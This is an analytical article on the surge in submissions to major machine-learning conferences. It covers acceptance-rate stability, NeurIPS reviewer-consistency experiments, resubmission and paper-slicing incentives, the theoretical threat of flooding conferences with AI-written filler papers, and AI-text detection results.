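# Gaming Peer Review at the Top AI Conferences as Submissions Surge

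## How do machine-learning conferences choose papers, and how fast have submissions grown?

Researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind most present-day AI, publish their main results at conferences. They submit full papers by a fixed deadline, and other researchers judge them without pay, a process called peer review. The organisers accept a minority of submissions, which are presented at the conference and published in its proceedings. The four largest conferences now each receive roughly 20,000 papers or more. NeurIPS, one of the four, received fewer than 10,000 in 2020.

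In many other sciences, researchers present work at a conference before publishing it in a journal. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that computer science conferences review full papers and are usually the final place of publication, and that researchers often rank them equal to or above journals. Machine learning does have journals, which accept papers all year. But when NeurIPS (2026) announced that 88 papers from three journals would also appear at its December meeting, it cited greater visibility as the benefit to their authors.

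NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, dates from 1987. ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, held its 43rd edition in Seoul in July 2026. ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, is younger and makes even its rejected papers public. AAAI is the general AI conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Language researchers mostly use ACL Rolling Review (ARR), a shared reviewing service for the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics. OpenReview, a nonprofit web platform, hosts the papers, reviews and researcher profiles for most of these venues. Each conference is named for the year it meets, so authors submitted their papers to ICLR 2027 in September 2026.

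### What an acceptance is worth

Program chairs are the researchers who run a conference's review process and set its rules for one year. The ICLR 2027 program chairs give several reasons for peer review, including that institutions use it to allocate jobs, tenure, grant money and computing power. They argue that publication serves as an intermediate signal of quality until a paper's real influence shows, which may take years. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) likewise write in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* that hiring committees, funders and promotion panels treat an acceptance as evidence that the paper is good.

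Institutions count acceptances too. Mila (2026), an AI institute in Montreal, advertised that its researchers had over 90 papers at NeurIPS 2026. National ranking lists grade conferences, so a panel can score a candidate without reading the candidate's papers. The conference directory MyHuiban shows NeurIPS with an A from the China Computer Federation and an A1 in Qualis, the Brazilian system.

The value of a paper for visas is less well documented. The criteria for the United States' O-1A visa, for people of extraordinary ability, include writing scholarly articles and judging others' work, but they don't name any conference. Nobody seems to have measured how much one NeurIPS paper helps a visa application or a job search. The evidence that an acceptance helps a career is mostly what job applicants and employers say.

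### One paper's way through review

The ICLR 2027 call for papers set deadlines of 18 September 2026 for the title and abstract and 25 September for the full paper. Authors also need OpenReview profiles, which list their employers and other ties so that the organisers can avoid assigning their colleagues and collaborators to review the paper.

Organisers reject some papers without full review, for breaking the rules or having an obvious defect. This is called a desk rejection. For 2027, ICLR added a rule that if an author was still over the conference's submission limits at the full-paper deadline, the organisers would desk-reject the excess papers at random.

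Reviewers typically browse the titles and abstracts of the remaining papers and bid on the ones they would like to review. Software then assigns reviewers to papers based on these bids, conflicts of interest and text similarity, a score of how close a submission is to a reviewer's own past papers. The weights vary, and NeurIPS relied less on bids in 2025 because some reviewers had abused them.

The paper then goes to three to five reviewers, who do not see the authors' names. Kim and colleagues report that ICML 2026 had three kinds of reviewers: volunteers whom the program chairs had recruited in advance, specialists brought in for a particular paper, and reciprocal reviewers, who are authors required to review in return for having their own papers reviewed. Each reviewer writes comments and gives a rating. From 2023 to 2025, ICLR's possible ratings were 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, where 5 meant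 marginally below the acceptance threshold and 6 marginally above it. Reviewers judge whether the evidence supports the claims, which the ICLR chairs call mostly objective, and whether the finding matters, which they call entirely subjective.

ICLR 2027 authors could read their reviews from 5 November. They may reply, usually to correct a misreading or report an extra experiment, and reviewers may then change their ratings. Arbuzov and colleagues found that among ICLR 2025 papers that reached a decision, reviewers raised 30% of ratings and lowered 1.5%. Authors who see little hope of acceptance often withdraw instead. That year, authors withdrew 56% of the lowest-scoring tenth of papers.

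An area chair, a senior researcher who oversees the reviews of a batch of papers, weighs the reviews and the authors' reply, then recommends accepting or rejecting each paper. Senior area chairs supervise the area chairs and discuss borderline cases. The program chairs make the final decisions, and ICML 2026 had four for 24,661 submissions.

Ratings inform this last stage but don't determine the outcome. In NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the chairs describe accepting papers that an area chair had defended against the reviewers, and rejecting some highly rated ones after an area chair found a serious flaw late in the process. Most accepted papers become posters, and a few get a talk. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* allowed twenty weeks between the full-paper deadline on 6 May and decisions on 24 September.

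That last date fell one day before ICLR's full-paper deadline, so authors who had already registered an abstract with ICLR could submit a paper there within a day of NeurIPS rejecting it. Submission counts can therefore include the same research several times.

### The counts

Conference organisers publish submission totals in retrospectives and fact sheets, such as ICLR's (2026). *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) collects several earlier totals, and Verma (2026) reports AAAI's figures in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*. The growth rates below are calculated from these counts and are yearly averages for periods longer than a year.

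| Conference | Earlier count | Later count | Growth a year | What the later count covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 9,467 (2020) | 21,575 (2025) | 18% | Valid main-track papers | NeurIPS |
| ICLR | 7,262 (2024) | 11,603 (2025) | 60% | Main-track submissions | *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* |
| ICLR | 11,603 (2025) | 19,525 (2026) | 68% | Valid, correctly formatted papers | ICLR |
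| ICML | 6,538 (2023) | 24,661 (2026) | 56% | All submissions, including 743 opinion-style "position" papers | Kim and colleagues |
| AAAI | About half the later count (2025) | Nearly 29,000 (2026) | About 100% | Submissions before compliance checks | Verma |

ACL Rolling Review (ARR) reviews papers in cycles, so its submission counts are not directly comparable to those of a yearly conference. Its May 2026 cycle alone drew about 17,000 submissions, according to its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026).

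The two newest totals are less certain. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) puts NeurIPS 2026 at 30,709 submissions, 42% more than the year before. It attributes the figure to the RIKEN Center for Advanced Intelligence Project, a Japanese research institute. The NeurIPS chairs do not appear to have published their own total.

As of early December 2026, the ICLR 2027 chairs have not published a submission total. The most reliable figure available is from Arbuzov and colleagues, who counted 40,458 papers with public ratings in an early-November snapshot, which excludes papers already withdrawn. *Change the Funnel* cites a report in *Nature* that the total was likely to exceed 60,000, and the computer scientist Hiemstra (2026) gave a figure of 60,000 in a Mastodon post on 8 October. He attached a screenshot in which another researcher, Denny Zhou, wrote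 that ICLR 2027 had drawn more submissions than all previous years combined, above a table whose last figure was 55,972.

That last number, 55,972, is probably the total for all earlier years of ICLR, which ICLR 2027 exceeded, and not the count for ICLR 2027 itself. Paper Copilot, an unofficial site that compiles conference statistics, lists yearly ICLR totals from 2013 to 2026 (with 2015 and 2016 missing) that add up to 55,993. If the figure of about 60,000 for ICLR 2027 is right, some 20,000 submissions had dropped out or had no public rating by early November. Unfinished abstracts, desk rejections and early withdrawals could all contribute, but no public breakdown exists.

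Gaps of this kind are common even for finished conferences, because "submission" can mean a registered abstract, a complete paper, a paper that passed the format checks or a paper that received reviews. AAAI-26 had nearly 29,000 submissions, of which 22,977 remained after compliance checks. Paper Copilot lists 11,672 papers for ICLR 2025 and 19,814 for ICLR 2026, slightly more than the official numbers. In its retrospective, ICLR (2026) reports 779 desk rejections, 5,042 withdrawals and 13,763 decisions, which add up to 59 more than its own stated total of 19,525.

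A conference's acceptance rate, the number of accepted papers divided by the number of submissions, depends on which submissions are counted. ICLR 2026 accepted 5,355 papers, which is 27.4% of all valid submissions but 38.9% if withdrawn and desk-rejected papers are excluded.

### Is the growth exponential?

Growth is exponential when a count rises by the same percentage every year. NeurIPS submissions have not grown this steadily. They fell slightly to 9,122 in 2021, rose by about 20% a year to 15,671 in 2024, and then grew faster, by 38% in 2025 and 42% in 2026. Steady growth of 18% a year from 2020 would have produced about 18,300 submissions in 2024, well above the actual number. The average in the table combines the flat start with the much faster growth of the past two years.

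According to Paper Copilot, ICLR grew from 490 submissions in 2017 to 19,814 in 2026, an average of 51% a year, or a doubling about every 20 months. Annual growth ranged from 14% in 2022 to 107% in 2018. In 2027, the number of reviewed papers rose 115%, from 18,791 to 40,458, whereas the trend from 2023 to 2025 would have given about 26,400. The table has only two data points each for ICML and AAAI, too few to show the pattern of their growth.

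### Before and after capable writing tools

ChatGPT, the first widely used large language model (LLM, an AI system that reads and writes text), appeared in November 2022, about two months after authors had submitted their papers to ICLR 2023. ICLR submissions grew tenfold from 2017 to 2023, or about 47% a year, before any such tool was in general use. They then grew fourfold from 2023 to 2026, or about 59% a year. The growth rate rose only modestly until the jump in 2027.

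The ICLR chairs write that much of the growth in submissions came before AI tools could play a substantive part in research. This holds up well for growth rates. It is harder to defend in raw numbers if ChatGPT is the dividing line, because yearly submissions rose by about 4,500 between 2017 and 2023 and by nearly 15,000 in the three years after. But early chatbots were far better at polishing prose than at producing a study. If the dividing line is instead the more capable systems of 2025, much of that later growth also came before it.

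The timing of the growth cannot establish that writing tools caused it. Submissions to CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction, grew by 112% between 2023 and 2026, while submissions to ICML grew by 277%. Authors at both had the same tools, so something else must explain at least part of the difference, perhaps the flow of people and money into machine learning.

The chairs attribute much of the latest rise to papers on which no author is qualified to review. By their count, these made up about 20% of ICLR 2026 submissions. Some come from students and others new to the field, and some, the chairs say, are plainly low-quality or AI-generated. Without these papers, ICLR 2026 would still have had about 15,600 submissions, 35% more than the total for ICLR 2025. Established researchers were also submitting more, and the chairs say many of them feel pressure to use AI tools to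 raise their output.

For 2027, the number of reviewed papers exceeded the earlier trend by about 14,000. Arbuzov and colleagues say the common explanation is that AI makes writing easier, but that their data don't test this.

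## What does a stable acceptance rate reward?

Conferences have responded to this growth mainly by accepting more papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that NeurIPS accepted 2,334 of 9,122 submissions in 2021. In 2025, the conference accepted 5,290 of 21,575. Accepted papers more than doubled, but the acceptance rate only fell from 25.6% to 24.5%, so an author submitting one more paper faces roughly the same odds as in 2021. Reviewers also often disagree about which papers to accept, so a mediocre paper, or one that another conference has just rejected, still has some chance of getting in.

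### How stable are the rates?

Shan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compiled main-track acceptance rates for 25 AI conferences from 2021 to 2025. They give one rate per conference and year but don't specify whether the denominator includes withdrawn and desk-rejected papers. NeurIPS averaged 25.5%, with a standard deviation (roughly, how far a single year tends to fall from the average) of 0.5 percentage points. ICLR averaged 31.2% with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, and ICML averaged 25.2% with 2.8. AAAI varied the most, with an average of 20.6% and a standard deviation of 3.2 points.

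ICML's larger figure comes from a single jump in 2023. A forum thread, *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?*, lists rates of about 22% in 2021 and 2022, then 27.9%, 27.5% and 26.9% in the next three years. The 2025 rate leaves desk-rejected papers out of the denominator. For 2026, ICML's fact sheet gives 6,552 accepted papers out of 24,661 submissions, or 26.6%. After the 2023 jump, ICML kept its rate within about a point and a half while submissions nearly quadrupled.

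Shan and colleagues call this stability an implicit policy choice. That seems likely, but the rate would also stay flat if the mix of good and bad papers never changed and reviewers applied a constant standard, or if reviewers graded each paper against the others they were assigned.

The acceptance rate isn't completely fixed, either. By Arbuzov and colleagues' count, ICLR accepted about 32% of reviewed papers in 2024 and 2025, but 28.5% in 2026 (5,355 of 18,791).

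The choice of denominator can affect the acceptance rate more than any of these yearly changes. ICLR 2026 had a rate of 27.4% with withdrawn and desk-rejected papers included, and 38.9% without them. The lower rate is closer to the chance of acceptance for a paper about to be submitted, while the higher rate applies to papers whose authors saw their reviews and chose not to withdraw.

### Did NeurIPS run out of room in 2025?

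One possible reason for a steady acceptance rate is that conference halls have room for only a limited number of posters. Sylvia, a user of the CSPaper forum, repeated a claim from Reddit that NeurIPS 2025 had rejected about 400 already accepted papers because of limited space. The claim came from one anonymous senior area chair. *Position* (Zhong, 2026) reports that two senior area chairs, Ahmad Beirami and Atlas Wang, objected under their own names to rejecting papers for lack of capacity.

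The NeurIPS program chairs, however, say that space played a negligible role in acceptance decisions. They write that they told senior area chairs about the space constraint and monitored it, but that the number of papers accepted after the final round of calibration was comfortably below what the venues could hold. In that round, the chairs compare borderline and unusual cases so that similar papers get similar decisions. NeurIPS's *2025 Senior Area Chair (SAC) Guidelines* likewise ask for calibration and discussion of borderline papers, and mention no target rate or space limit.

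Both accounts could be partly right. Senior area chairs who had heard that space was short may have rejected more borderline papers than they needed to, which would also leave the total below capacity. The program chairs confirm some late reversals. Besides the highly rated papers that they rejected over serious flaws, they reversed 11 decisions because a co-author had been a grossly negligent reviewer. They don't give a total, so the figure of 400 remains unconfirmed. If NeurIPS had accepted 400 more papers, its acceptance rate would have been 26.4%.

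In arguing that their decisions had kept to the usual standard, the chairs also point out that the 24.5% rate was on par with earlier years. A familiar rate seems to have reassured them that the process had worked, even if nobody set a target.

ICML provides a rough test of the space explanation. Its program chairs, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, explain in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that authors could publish an accepted paper that year without attending or presenting a poster. An accepted paper therefore no longer always needed floor space, yet the acceptance rate stayed at about 27%. Many authors presumably still wanted to attend, so the test isn't conclusive, but it suggests that habit matters at least as much as space.

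### What happened when two committees judged the same papers?

NeurIPS program chairs have run two consistency experiments to measure how much a decision depends on who reviews the paper. In each, two independent committees judged the same submissions.

Cortes and Lawrence ran the first in 2014 and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They chose about a tenth of 1,678 submissions at random. They split the reviewers randomly into two committees and divided the area chairs by hand so that both committees had the necessary expertise. Authors replied separately to each set of reviews. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on 43.

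Beygelzimer and colleagues, the program chairs in 2021, repeated the experiment with 882 papers. They randomly split the reviewers separately for each paper and didn't tell the committees that a second copy existed. The conference accepted a paper if either committee recommended it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw. This rule let in 92 papers that would otherwise have been rejected.

| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
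|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random choice at the same rate | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |
| Source | Cortes and Lawrence | Beygelzimer and colleagues |

A different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Random selection in 2021 would have rejected 77% of them, so the committees agreed more than they would have by chance.

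The apparent improvement between the two experiments comes from how the chairs counted. In 2021 they included 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews, and counted these as agreements. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers, slightly more than in 2014.

When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the area chairs and senior area chairs of disputed papers why the committees had disagreed, 48% of the answers described a borderline paper. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. Cortes and Lawrence trace the inconsistency to the reviewers' scores. After correcting for how generously each reviewer scored, they estimated that about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that the paper's other reviewers didn't share.

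Greater selectivity would have made acceptance at NeurIPS 2021 more arbitrary. If the conference had accepted only the 3% of papers that its committees picked for talks and short "spotlight" presentations, a different committee would have changed 89% of the list of accepted papers. At a 34% acceptance rate, it would have changed 43% of the list.

The experiments measure consistency, not accuracy. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. As a rough check on accuracy, they compared reviewers' scores with later citations. They found no significant correlation among accepted papers and a weak one among rejected papers (0.22, where 1 is a perfect match), which suggests that reviewers are better at spotting weak papers than at ranking good ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality,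 though, and acceptance itself may attract them.

The 2014 estimate that half the list would change is imprecise because it rests on about 40 acceptances per committee. Cortes and Lawrence put the plausible range for the share of accepted papers staying on the list at roughly 38% to 64%. In 2021, some authors put more effort into defending the copy with the better reviews, and for 50 papers they replied only to that copy's reviewers. This uneven effort may have created some of the disagreement.

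Neither experiment can show how consistent review is now, since both came before the recent surge. Later estimates use public ICLR ratings instead of duplicate reviews. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) fitted a statistical model to the final ratings of ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025 and simulated two committees for each paper. The simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no robust trend over time. Huang also checked the method against the 2021 experiment, assuming four reviewers per paper. It estimated 21.9% disagreement, below the actual 26.6%, so it probably makes review look more consistent than it is.

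Arbuzov and colleagues, by contrast, found that ratings are getting less informative. In their simulations, a second set of reviewers would have accepted 56% of the same papers in 2023, 52% in 2026 and 47% in 2027. The two findings are compatible because Arbuzov and colleagues used ratings from before the authors replied and the reviewers discussed the papers. They found no clear trend in final ratings up to 2025 either. They attribute most of the drop in 2027 to ICLR using fewer reviews per paper and a coarser rating scale.

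### Why does another try pay?

Suppose each submission has an independent 25% chance of acceptance. The chance that a paper is rejected four times in a row is 0.75⁴, or about 32%, so a paper submitted up to four times has about a 68% chance of being accepted. Four different papers submitted once each have the same chance of at least one acceptance, and they produce one acceptance on average.

Noise alone would make repeated tries worthwhile. The stable rate adds something else: the odds don't get worse when everybody submits more. If NeurIPS had instead kept to 5,290 places in 2026, the reported 30,709 submissions would have cut the acceptance rate to 17%, and four tries at that rate give only 53%. With a constant rate, every hundred extra submissions bring about 25 extra places. (The same arithmetic makes denominator gaming possible, where someone adds weak papers to the pool to help the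 others in.)

However, the 68% figure is too high for most papers. It applies to a paper with a 25% chance at every submission, but a conference that accepts 25% of papers receives some that almost any committee would accept and many that almost none would. If reviewers always agreed, resubmitting a rejected paper unchanged would never succeed.

The 2021 experiment shows that real review lies between these extremes. On average, each committee accepted 22.7% of the papers. If their decisions had been independent, at least one committee would have accepted 40% of the papers. The actual figure was 34% (302 of 882). A paper that one committee rejected still had a 15% chance of acceptance by the other, compared with the 22.7% average.

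A real resubmission also differs from the experiment. Authors may have improved the paper, which raises its chances. But in a small research area, the same reviewer may get the paper again at the next conference and reject it for the same reason.

### How much of the pool is old papers?

Rejected papers that come back add to the load. Suppose authors write n new papers per review cycle, conferences accept a share a of everything they receive, and authors resubmit a share r of the rejected papers in the next cycle. If the total number of submissions, S, has settled down, it consists of the new papers plus the returning ones:

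S = n + r(1 − a)S, which gives S = n / (1 − r(1 − a)).

With r = 0.8 and an acceptance rate of 25%, the total is 2.5n, so 60% of the papers under review have been rejected before. Raising the acceptance rate to 35% lowers the total to 2.1n. Conferences would review about 17% fewer submissions and accept about 17% more papers, because fewer papers would need several rounds of review.

This calculation holds even if decisions aren't independent, because a fixed acceptance rate fixes the number of rejected papers, whichever ones they are. It does assume that n stays constant. If the number of new papers grew by 15% each cycle, the total at a 25% acceptance rate would be about 2.1n, because the returning papers would come from earlier cycles with fewer new papers.

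If authors resubmitted every rejected paper until it got in, r would be 1 and the total would be n divided by a, or 4n at a 25% rate. Conferences would then accept n papers per cycle whatever rate they chose. A lower rate would only make authors wait longer and reviewers read more.

The value of 0.8 is an assumption, since the real share is uncertain. In *Science Utopia?* (2026), a simulation of research communities, 82% to 84% of rejected papers were eventually resubmitted. In the version with a growing population of researchers, resubmissions made up 61% of submissions in the tenth year. That is close to the 60% above, but a simulation can't establish how real researchers behave.

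Cortes and Lawrence looked for the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found 427 of them published elsewhere, so authors resubmitted at least a third. The true share is probably a good deal higher, because the search would have missed many papers whose titles changed and didn't count those that other venues also rejected. If authors resubmitted only half of rejected papers (r = 0.5), the total would be 1.6n at a 25% acceptance rate and 1.5n at 35%, and accepting more papers would save much less work.

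### What if accepting more papers attracts weaker ones?

The formula treats the number of new papers as given, but authors decide what to submit partly based on their chances of acceptance. *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) models this decision as a game. A prestigious conference announces how good a paper's reviews must be for acceptance. Authors then choose between submitting there and using a guaranteed but less valuable outlet, such as a preprint site. If the conference rejects the paper, they face the same choice again.

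Let V be the value of acceptance at the prestigious conference, where the guaranteed outlet is worth 1. Let η be the fraction of a publication's value that remains after waiting one more round. In the simplest version, authors know exactly how good their paper is. They should submit and keep resubmitting whenever the chance of acceptance in a round is above (1 − η)/(V − η).

For example, if acceptance is worth three times as much as the alternative and a round's delay reduces the alternative's value by 10%, the cutoff is 0.1/2.1, or just under 5%. It's then rational to keep submitting a paper that reviewers would reject 19 times out of 20. If the delay halves the alternative's value, the cutoff rises to 20%. More prestige and more patience both lead authors to submit weaker papers.

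In what Zhang and colleagues call the resubmission paradox, the conference eventually accepts every paper that authors think worth submitting, even though it may reject most of them in any given round. The quality of the programme therefore depends on which papers authors choose to submit, and the conference has to set the bar for each round higher than the quality it wants.

This is a serious objection to the reduction from 2.5n to 2.1n. If a conference lowers its bar, more papers become worth submitting, and reviewers will reject many of these additional papers several times too. Whether the total load rises or falls depends on how many papers are close to the new cutoff, since those go through the most rounds of review. Nobody can work out that number from a conference's submission count, because it excludes the papers authors held back.

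Unlike the authors in the model, real authors tend to overestimate their chances of acceptance. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked NeurIPS 2021 authors to predict theirs, the median answer was about 70%, nearly three times the actual acceptance rate. Overconfident authors will submit papers that a well-informed author would send elsewhere. When Zhang and colleagues tested a version of the model in which authors are unsure of their paper's quality and learn from reviews, the conference got a worse trade-off between quality and reviewing work.

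The modelled conference also sets a standard and lets the acceptance rate vary, whereas a conference that aims for a constant rate has to lower its standard when more weak papers arrive. This makes submitting weak papers even more attractive.

### Resubmitting, slicing and duplicating

The simplest response for an author is to send a rejected paper to the next conference unchanged. Zhong argues that this has essentially no immediate downside for authors, even if the reviewers found critical flaws. One committee often misses what another has found, so leaving a flaw in place can be a reasonable gamble.

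*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) examines a related case, ICLR papers that reviewers had flagged for ethical concerns. The study traced how the papers changed when authors resubmitted them, and included interviews with authors. Authors had reason to make concessions while a decision was pending. After a rejection, the original reviewers had no more influence, and the next ones might not raise the concern. Many authors do revise, but how many papers come back unchanged is still an open question. Good papers also need second chances. In the simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, ICLR 2027 rejected one in four of the papers that belonged in the top tenth.

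Authors can also split their work into what Agarwal and colleagues call "thinly sliced contributions", large numbers of papers with small variations on the same theme. As an illustration, suppose one substantial paper has a 40% chance of acceptance, and its authors could instead divide it into four thin papers with a 15% chance each. The single paper yields 0.4 acceptances on average, while the four thin papers yield 0.6 but take four times as much reviewing. Splitting a paper into four increases the expected number of acceptances whenever each thin paper has more than a quarter of the original's chance.

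Slicing works best when the reviewers of one slice don't know about the others, because each slice then looks more original than it is. ICML 2026 therefore required authors to treat their other submissions to the conference as prior work. They had to cite and discuss any related ones and attach anonymous copies, or risk desk rejection.

Submitting near-duplicates goes further, putting several versions of the same paper under review at once. During the 2026 review process, the ICLR chairs wrote that they knew of possible cases in which authors had submitted slightly different variants, some perhaps paraphrased by an LLM, without citing the others. They didn't say how many. Chairs at both conferences say generative AI has made the problem worse, but neither group has published figures showing by how much.

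The 2021 NeurIPS experiment gives an idea of how much a duplicate helps, because it gave 882 papers two chances in the same cycle. Their chance of at least one acceptance was 34%, compared with 23% for a single copy. Some authors with two copies concentrated on the one with better reviews, and authors with a single copy were 45% more likely than those with two to withdraw after seeing their reviews.

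### Should reviewers know about an earlier rejection?

Conferences could discourage repeated submissions by requiring authors to disclose rejections from other venues, and several had begun to require this by 2020. *Experiments with the ICML 2020 peer-review process* (Stelmakh, 2020) describes a test of whether such disclosure biases reviewers. The researchers recruited 134 junior reviewers from five leading US universities and gave each one of 19 machine-learning papers to review as if for ICML. Before the reviewers started reading, the researchers told a randomly chosen group of them that their paper was a resubmission.

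Those reviewers scored the papers almost one point lower on a 10-point scale (95% confidence interval: 0.24 to 1.30 points). The researchers assigned the information at random, so the papers' actual quality can't explain the difference. But the reviewers were all junior and their scores didn't affect any acceptance decisions, so experienced reviewers at a real conference might react more or less strongly.

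An earlier rejection carries some information. In 2021, papers that one committee rejected did worse than average with the other. But about half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other, so a reviewer who marks down every resubmission will punish many authors for bad luck. Stelmakh suggests revealing a paper's history only after reviewers submit their initial reviews. Zhang and colleagues found in their model that keeping track of past reviews could reduce the reviewing load without lowering quality, although in some cases the reduction was small.

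Public rejections may already discourage some authors. In the survey *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), 28.4% of authors said they sometimes avoid conferences such as ICLR that publish rejected papers and their reviews. Many feared that later reviewers would hold the rejection against them, and some said they held back unfinished papers. Holding back unfinished papers helps reviewers, but it hasn't contained the growth in submissions, which have recently risen faster at ICLR than at NeurIPS, where rejected papers stay private by default.

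## Can someone flood a conference with AI-written papers to help their own?

In theory, someone could do this if the program chairs keep the acceptance rate fixed regardless of what is submitted. Someone who adds thousands of hopeless papers then creates extra places for other papers, including some of their own. Shan, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* that AI systems able to write whole papers have made this a practical threat. However, nobody seems to have documented a deliberate case, and a single author would gain very little.

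### How filler papers create places

Let N_h be the number of genuine papers, N_a the number of fillers and a the acceptance rate that the chairs aim for. The conference accepts a(N_h + N_a) papers. If reviewers reject every filler, all of these places go to genuine papers, whose own acceptance rate becomes

a(N_h + N_a) / N_h = a(1 + N_a/N_h).

For example, a conference with 20,000 genuine papers and a 25% acceptance rate accepts 5,000. If someone submits 4,000 filler papers and the chairs still accept 25% of all submissions, they accept 6,000. If they reject all the fillers, the acceptance rate for genuine papers rises to 30%.

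The result doesn't depend much on reviewers catching every filler. If they accept fillers at a rate f, the genuine papers' acceptance rate rises by (a − f)N_a/N_h. If they accepted one filler in a hundred, the genuine papers' rate would be 29.8%, compared with 30% if they rejected them all.

### What would the attacker gain?

An attacker with ten genuine papers of average quality could expect 2.5 acceptances without the fillers and 3 with them. The 4,000 fillers therefore add half an acceptance for the attacker, while almost all of the roughly 1,000 new places go to other people's papers.

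Shan and colleagues estimate, partly from earlier work, that producing and submitting a filler costs less than $4. At about $3.30 each, 4,000 fillers would cost about $13,000. An attacker would need 8,000 fillers for each extra acceptance, at a cost of about $27,000. So a machine-written paper with better than a 1 in 8,000 chance of acceptance is worth more to the attacker as an ordinary submission than as a filler. People who can produce plausible papers in bulk therefore have a much stronger reason to try to get them accepted than to use them as fillers.

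The gain of half an acceptance is an average, and most of the benefit goes to borderline papers. Ten papers just below the old bar would gain more, and ten excellent ones would gain almost nothing. The gain also grows with the number of papers the attacker is trying to help. A laboratory with 300 such papers would get about 15 extra acceptances, although more people would probably have to keep the secret.

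Reviewers would bear most of the burden. ICLR reports that 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews for its 2026 conference, or about four each. With four reviews per paper, 4,000 fillers would occupy roughly 3,800 reviewers. Shan and colleagues add that an attacker could send the same rejected fillers to one conference after another.

### What if the chairs don't hold one overall rate?

The calculation changes if chairs hold the acceptance rate constant within each subject area, remove filler papers early or apply a fixed quality standard. The table shows how each would affect an attacker with ten average papers, again starting from a 25% acceptance rate.

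| How the conference decides | Genuine papers | Fillers submitted | Genuine papers' acceptance rate | Attacker's extra acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rate for the whole conference | 20,000 | 4,000 | 30% | 0.5 |
| A separate rate for each subject area | 200 in the area | 40 | 30% | 0.5 |
| One overall rate, with half the fillers desk-rejected and not counted | 20,000 | 4,000 | 27.5% | 0.25 |
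| A fixed standard of quality | 20,000 | 4,000 | 25% | 0 |

If small areas had separate acceptance rates, 40 filler papers could have the same effect as 4,000. There is no good evidence that the large conferences set such rates, but an area chair who habitually recommends the best quarter of each batch would create the same weakness without a formal rule. An attacker would still have to get the fillers into the right batch, and a sudden surge in a small field would be easier to notice.

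Desk rejection protects a conference from filler papers only if the chairs leave desk-rejected papers out of their target acceptance rate. If chairs tried to hold a rate that counts those papers, such as ICLR's published 27.4%, the fillers would lead them to accept more papers even if no reviewer read the fillers.

If chairs ignore the acceptance rate and accept every paper above a fixed standard, they still accept 5,000 papers, and the overall rate falls to 20.8%. Real conferences are probably somewhere in between. ICLR's acceptance rate for reviewed papers fell by a few points as submissions surged in 2026, so the number of accepted papers did not rise in proportion to submissions.

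### Shan and colleagues' replies to objections

Shan and colleagues argue that conferences can't rely on software to spot AI-written papers, because detectors wrongly flag human writing too often for such serious decisions, and people can adapt their text until it passes. Much of their evidence on wrongly flagged writing dates from 2023, and newer detectors perform considerably better.

Another objection is that chairs could screen out suspicious papers before review. They answer that screening moves the work from reviewers to chairs, who would have to judge thousands of flagged papers. Quick screening could also penalise researchers who use AI to translate or polish their English, and attackers would learn what gets through. The extra work for chairs seems the strongest of these points, since there are few chairs. It's less convincing as a reason to think the attack would still benefit the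 attackers, because even imperfect screening reduces an already small gain.

They see the stable acceptance rate as the root problem. If a conference committed in advance to a range for the number of accepted papers, fillers would no longer create places. They concede that this could force the conference to reject good work in a strong year. The commitment also wouldn't reduce the reviewing load if people still submitted fillers.

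Shan and colleagues call the threat potential and don't report anyone using it to shift an acceptance rate. The closest recorded example is from ICLR 2026, where the chairs suspected some authors of submitting near-duplicate papers. Those authors were more likely seeking several chances for the same work than trying to enlarge the pool. A real attack might be hard to recognise, though, because a filler paper looks much like a bad paper that someone hopes to publish.

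### How many submissions are written by AI?

Some of the best evidence comes from the NeurIPS position paper track, which takes papers that argue for a view about the field. For 2026, its chairs required people to write the papers substantially themselves and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes. The chairs checked 969 submissions with Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, and 273 of them (28.2%) got the maximum score of 100% (NeurIPS, 2026).

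Pangram divides a paper into passages of about 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. It flags a passage if the probability is above 75%. The score is the share of the paper in flagged passages, so 100% means that Pangram flagged every passage, but people may still have written some of the sentences.

The chairs compared the track with other sets of papers, including some from FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

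| Papers | Number checked | Score of 50% or more | Score of 90% or more | Score of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAccT 2022, accepted | 159 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FAccT 2025, accepted | 204 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| NeurIPS datasets track 2025 | 996 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS datasets track 2026 | 996 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
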